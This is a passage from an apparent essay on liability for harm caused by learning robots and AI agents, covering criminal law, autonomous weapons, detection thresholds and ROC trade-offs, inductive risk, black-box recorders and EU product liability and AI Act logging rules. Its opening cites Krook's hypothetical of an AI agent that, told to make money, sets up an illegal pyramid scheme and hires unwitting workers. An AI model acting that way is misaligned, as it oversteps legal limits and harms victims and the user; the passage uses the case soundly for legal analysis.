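Criminal law is a harder test for the 2006 reply, because a crime usually requires intent. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through freelancing websites to do the physical work. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The law does not treat the agent as a person or as capable of intent. Each hired worker may know only about their own task, which looks harmless. Krook finds clear liability in only one of 20 combinations of scenario and party, although five of the 20 concern the agent itself, which cannot be liable under present law.

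The victims might still recover their money in a civil court, as Marino and Tamburrini would expect, but liability without fault would not make anybody guilty of fraud, which requires an intent that nobody had. Krook proposes creating offences that do not require intent. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for risks to society as a whole. Courts could then convict somebody, but these offences need more justification than *ubi commoda ibi incommoda* can provide. That principle is a fair reason to make people who profit from a machine pay for the damage it does, but hardly a reason to give them a criminal record.

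Tamburrini later wrote about autonomous weapons, for which compensation is plainly not enough. In *What makes human control over weapon systems "meaningful"?* (2019), he and the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso call for human control over these weapons, partly so that somebody is accountable for what they do. This looks like a reversal, because in 2006 he had argued that responsibility does not require control.

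The two positions are compatible, because different harms call for different kinds of responsibility. If an autonomous weapon destroys a school, paying the families does not settle whether anybody committed a war crime. That normally depends on what a person knew and intended, so an army that wants somebody to be accountable must keep a person in sufficient control of the attack. Marino and Tamburrini denied that compensation requires control, but they never denied that blame does. When a robot knocks over a child at home, compensation is a large part of what the family needs.

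The work on weapons conflicts with their broader statement that learning robots present no responsibility gaps. A weapon that learns is also a learning robot, and if someone were always accountable even without human control, accountability would be little reason to insist on that control.

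## What developers and lawmakers owe before harm occurs

Retrospective responsibility concerns harm already done, as when parents ask who must answer for an injury to their child. Marino and Tamburrini also discuss prospective responsibility, the duties people must meet before a robot hurts anyone. Retrospective responsibility partly depends on prospective responsibility, because a court can make a careful manufacturer pay only if the law already provides for it, and investigators can reconstruct an accident more easily if engineers built the robot to keep records.

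### Who should write the rules

Marino and Tamburrini think computer scientists, roboticists and their professional organisations should play a large part in writing the liability rules for learning robots. Besides acting as whistle-blowers, these experts should systematically evaluate the risks and benefits of particular uses, and steer research towards better methods of learning.

But they also want wider groups involved, because some of the questions are not technical. Drawing on a 2006 workshop paper by Capurro and colleagues, they ask who benefits from learning robots, whether access to them can be fair, and which economic and military interests lie behind them. They also ask whether robots could promote or violate human rights, such as the right to live independently. An engineer may be able to estimate how often a robot will drop the elderly man it lifts out of bed, but that doesn't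 qualify the engineer to decide whether the risk is worth taking to keep him out of a care home.

Marino and Tamburrini don't explain how these groups would take part, or who would decide if the groups and the engineers disagreed. They also don't connect the proposal to their technical work, although that work provides the best argument for it.

### Errors that are not equally bad

Learning theory, as Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro describe it, counts errors regardless of their consequences. In their example, a robot may stop for no reason if its face detector reports a face that isn't there (a false positive), but it may run into someone the detector misses (a false negative). They conclude that a developer should care more about false negatives than false positives, even if the detector then makes more errors overall.

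A detector's sensitivity is how often it finds a person when one is present, and its specificity is how often it reports nobody when nobody is present. Most detectors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the robot acts as if a person is present. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, because the robot misses fewer people, but it usually lowers specificity.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. It plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, for every threshold. A perfect detector would find every person with no false alarms, which would put it in the top left corner of the graph. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. *Learning robots interacting with humans* refers readers for details of the method partly to a paper on clinical medicine, where doctors face the same trade-off in diagnosis.

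Suppose engineers test two thresholds on 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain a person:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Misses (100 cases with a person) | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms (900 cases without) | 45 | 135 |
| All errors | 50 | 136 |
| Cost if a miss counts 100 and a false alarm 1 | 545 | 235 |

Setting A makes far fewer errors, but B does less than half as much harm if a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm. B avoids four misses and causes 90 extra false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 22.5 times worse.

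One of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer cells, already used this idea. Its designers combined several neural networks and had the program call a cell normal only if every network did. If three networks each missed 10% of cancer cells and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss the same cancer cell only 0.1% of the time. But if each also raised a false alarm on 10% of healthy cells, the program would flag about 27% of them. The designers could therefore choose which kind of mistake the program would mostly make, even though they could not predict which cells it would get wrong.

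Computer scientists had a general theory for such cases too. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Charles Elkan showed how to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable answer. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should assume that a person is there whenever the probability is above 1/101, or about 1%. The complaint about equal errors therefore applies to the basic PAC model but not to machine learning as a whole. The 2008 article doesn't cite Elkan.

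### What the curve leaves out

Engineers can only measure an ROC curve on the data they have, so the method needs representative data as much as ordinary testing does. The numbers in the table are also uncertain. One miss in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 5.4%, so setting B might be no more sensitive than A appears to be. And the one person B missed might be the only crawling baby in the test, so an average sensitivity of 0.99 could hide a failure to detect babies.

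The best setting also depends on how often people are present. If the same robot works at night in a warehouse, where perhaps 10 cases in 1,000 contain a person, setting A will produce on average 0.5 misses and 49.5 false alarms, and setting B 0.1 misses and 148.5 false alarms. If each miss still counts as much as 100 false alarms, the weighted total is about 100 for A and 159 for B, so A is now the better setting. A manufacturer that chose B for homes would have to repeat the calculation for warehouses.

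False alarms can also cause harm. A robot that stops suddenly while helping somebody down the stairs may cause a fall, and a driverless car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind. If a kitchen robot stops in 15% of the cases where the room is empty, its owner may look for a way to switch the detector off, which would leave the robot unable to detect anyone. So the figure of 1 for a false alarm is an average over very different situations.

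Someone still has to decide how much worse a miss is, because no amount of data can determine that. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that before accepting a hypothesis, scientists must decide how strong the evidence has to be, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. They should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

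Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act on them. This is reasonable for a scientist advising a government, but a robot in a kitchen has to move or stop. If its engineers set the threshold for detecting a person at whatever gives the fewest errors, they have in effect decided that missing a person is no worse than a false alarm.

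Rudner's argument gives Marino and Tamburrini the reason they needed for consulting people other than engineers, although the 2008 article doesn't cite him either. Engineers can report that setting B prevents four misses and adds 90 false alarms. Whether that is a good exchange depends on values, and the people who will live with the robot have at least as much right as engineers to decide. They would not have to agree on exactly how much worse it is to miss a person than to raise a false alarm, because anyone who thinks it is more than 22.5 times worse should choose B.

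### Precaution and a black box

In the D5 report, Weber and colleagues recommend assessing the risks of learning robots case by case. This fits the warehouse example, where the same detector needs a different setting, and it avoids drawing the same conclusion about a vacuum cleaner and a robot that lifts patients.

They also call for measured precaution. Testing cannot prove that a learning robot could do no harm, so if regulators required that proof before sale, they would have to ban all learning robots. A measured approach would demand more evidence where the possible damage is worse or less well understood. That seems sensible, though regulators would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, which is the problem Rudner raised.

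Weber and colleagues want extra care in open spaces and on battlefields. Representative data is hard to obtain in both. A manufacturer can visit a few hundred homes before designing a home robot, but almost anyone or anything may turn up in a public square. Battlefields are harder still, because the enemy has a motive to create situations that the robot's training did not cover.

Their most concrete proposal is a black-box recorder like those in aircraft. It would store what the robot sensed and did, so investigators could work out what happened before an accident. The family could use the record to show that the robot pet galloped before the child fell, which would help them claim compensation. The record would also give them part of the explanation that money alone does not provide.

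How much investigators can learn from a recorder depends on whether the robot still learns. If its network stopped changing before the sale, they can feed the recorded images into an identical copy and change one detail at a time, for instance the colour of the child's clothes, to find out which details affected the robot's behaviour. If the robot kept learning in the flat, they also need the network as it was on the day of the accident. A network of a billion numbers at 16 bits each takes up 2 gigabytes, so a year of nightly copies would take up 730 gigabytes, which is affordable. A harder problem is that the recorder also records the family, who may not want their private life stored in case of an accident.

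### The new product liability rules

The European Union has since adopted rules on several of these points. The main one is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

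Under the new directive, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to what Marino and Tamburrini wanted, but narrower, because a company isn't liable just because it profits from the robot. The family must also prove that the robot was defective, so they would have no claim under these rules if a court found it was as safe as anyone could expect.

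Families do get help proving their claims. If a family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

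The directive also requires courts, when judging whether a product is defective, to consider the effect of its ability to learn after the sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The maker of the robot pet could try this defence, since the pet learned to gallop in its owner's flat. But the defence fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can send the robot updates has that control.

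Another defence poses a greater problem for the argument that learning robots leave no responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product reached the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control. If some errors escape every reasonable test, as Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro hold, this defence could excuse manufacturers in the very cases where the three wanted liability without fault. The rule that removes the defence for defects arising later does not remove this one.

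But the gap is probably small. The test is what science could have discovered, not what the company knew or could afford to find out. A court might also decide that the relevant defect was a tendency to fail in unfamiliar rooms, which engineers know about, rather than the particular failure that hurt the child. Because the defence covers the whole period of the manufacturer's control, it should become hard to use once accident reports have revealed the fault. The gap therefore mainly affects the first people harmed by a failure that nobody could have found.

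Member states can also close the gap. The European Union allows them to keep laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and to introduce new ones for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and justified by the public interest. A state could do this for home robots. Where nobody is liable under the directive, it could compensate victims of defective products from a special scheme, preferably one not funded with public money. That preference fits Marino and Tamburrini's view better than Matthias's, which left the public to bear such losses.

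A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have adapted the rules for other civil claims outside contracts, such as a claim that a care home used its robot negligently. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the directive was meant to strengthen claimants' procedural protection, and the Commission abandoned it because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) made the decision official that October. Such claims therefore remain mostly a matter of national law, and a family's chances against a negligent care home may depend on which country they live in.

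### The black box in European law

The EU's AI Act, which sets safety duties according to risk, requires something like the recorder that Weber and colleagues proposed. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists the purposes of these logs, which include identifying situations in which the system may present a risk and monitoring it after the sale. A manufacturer could therefore use the logs to find a dangerous pattern before anyone was hurt, as well as to investigate accidents.

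This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A company may keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

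Under the same regulation, the logging article no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes many robots. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover a robot's AI only if it counts as high-risk, for example because it performs a safety function, such as detecting when a person comes near and stopping the robot's arm. Software that only makes a robot fold laundry faster does not perform a safety function unless its failure would endanger someone.

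Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Tamburrini, Marino and Santoro relied on a duty to follow accepted standards for learning systems. The delay in producing standards weakens that duty, because manufacturers cannot follow standards that do not exist yet.

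Until the logging duty starts, product liability gives manufacturers mixed incentives to install a recorder. The European Union's new directive requires them to disclose only evidence they have, so a company that records nothing has no logs to give an injured family. But that company would also find it harder to rebut a presumption that its robot was defective.
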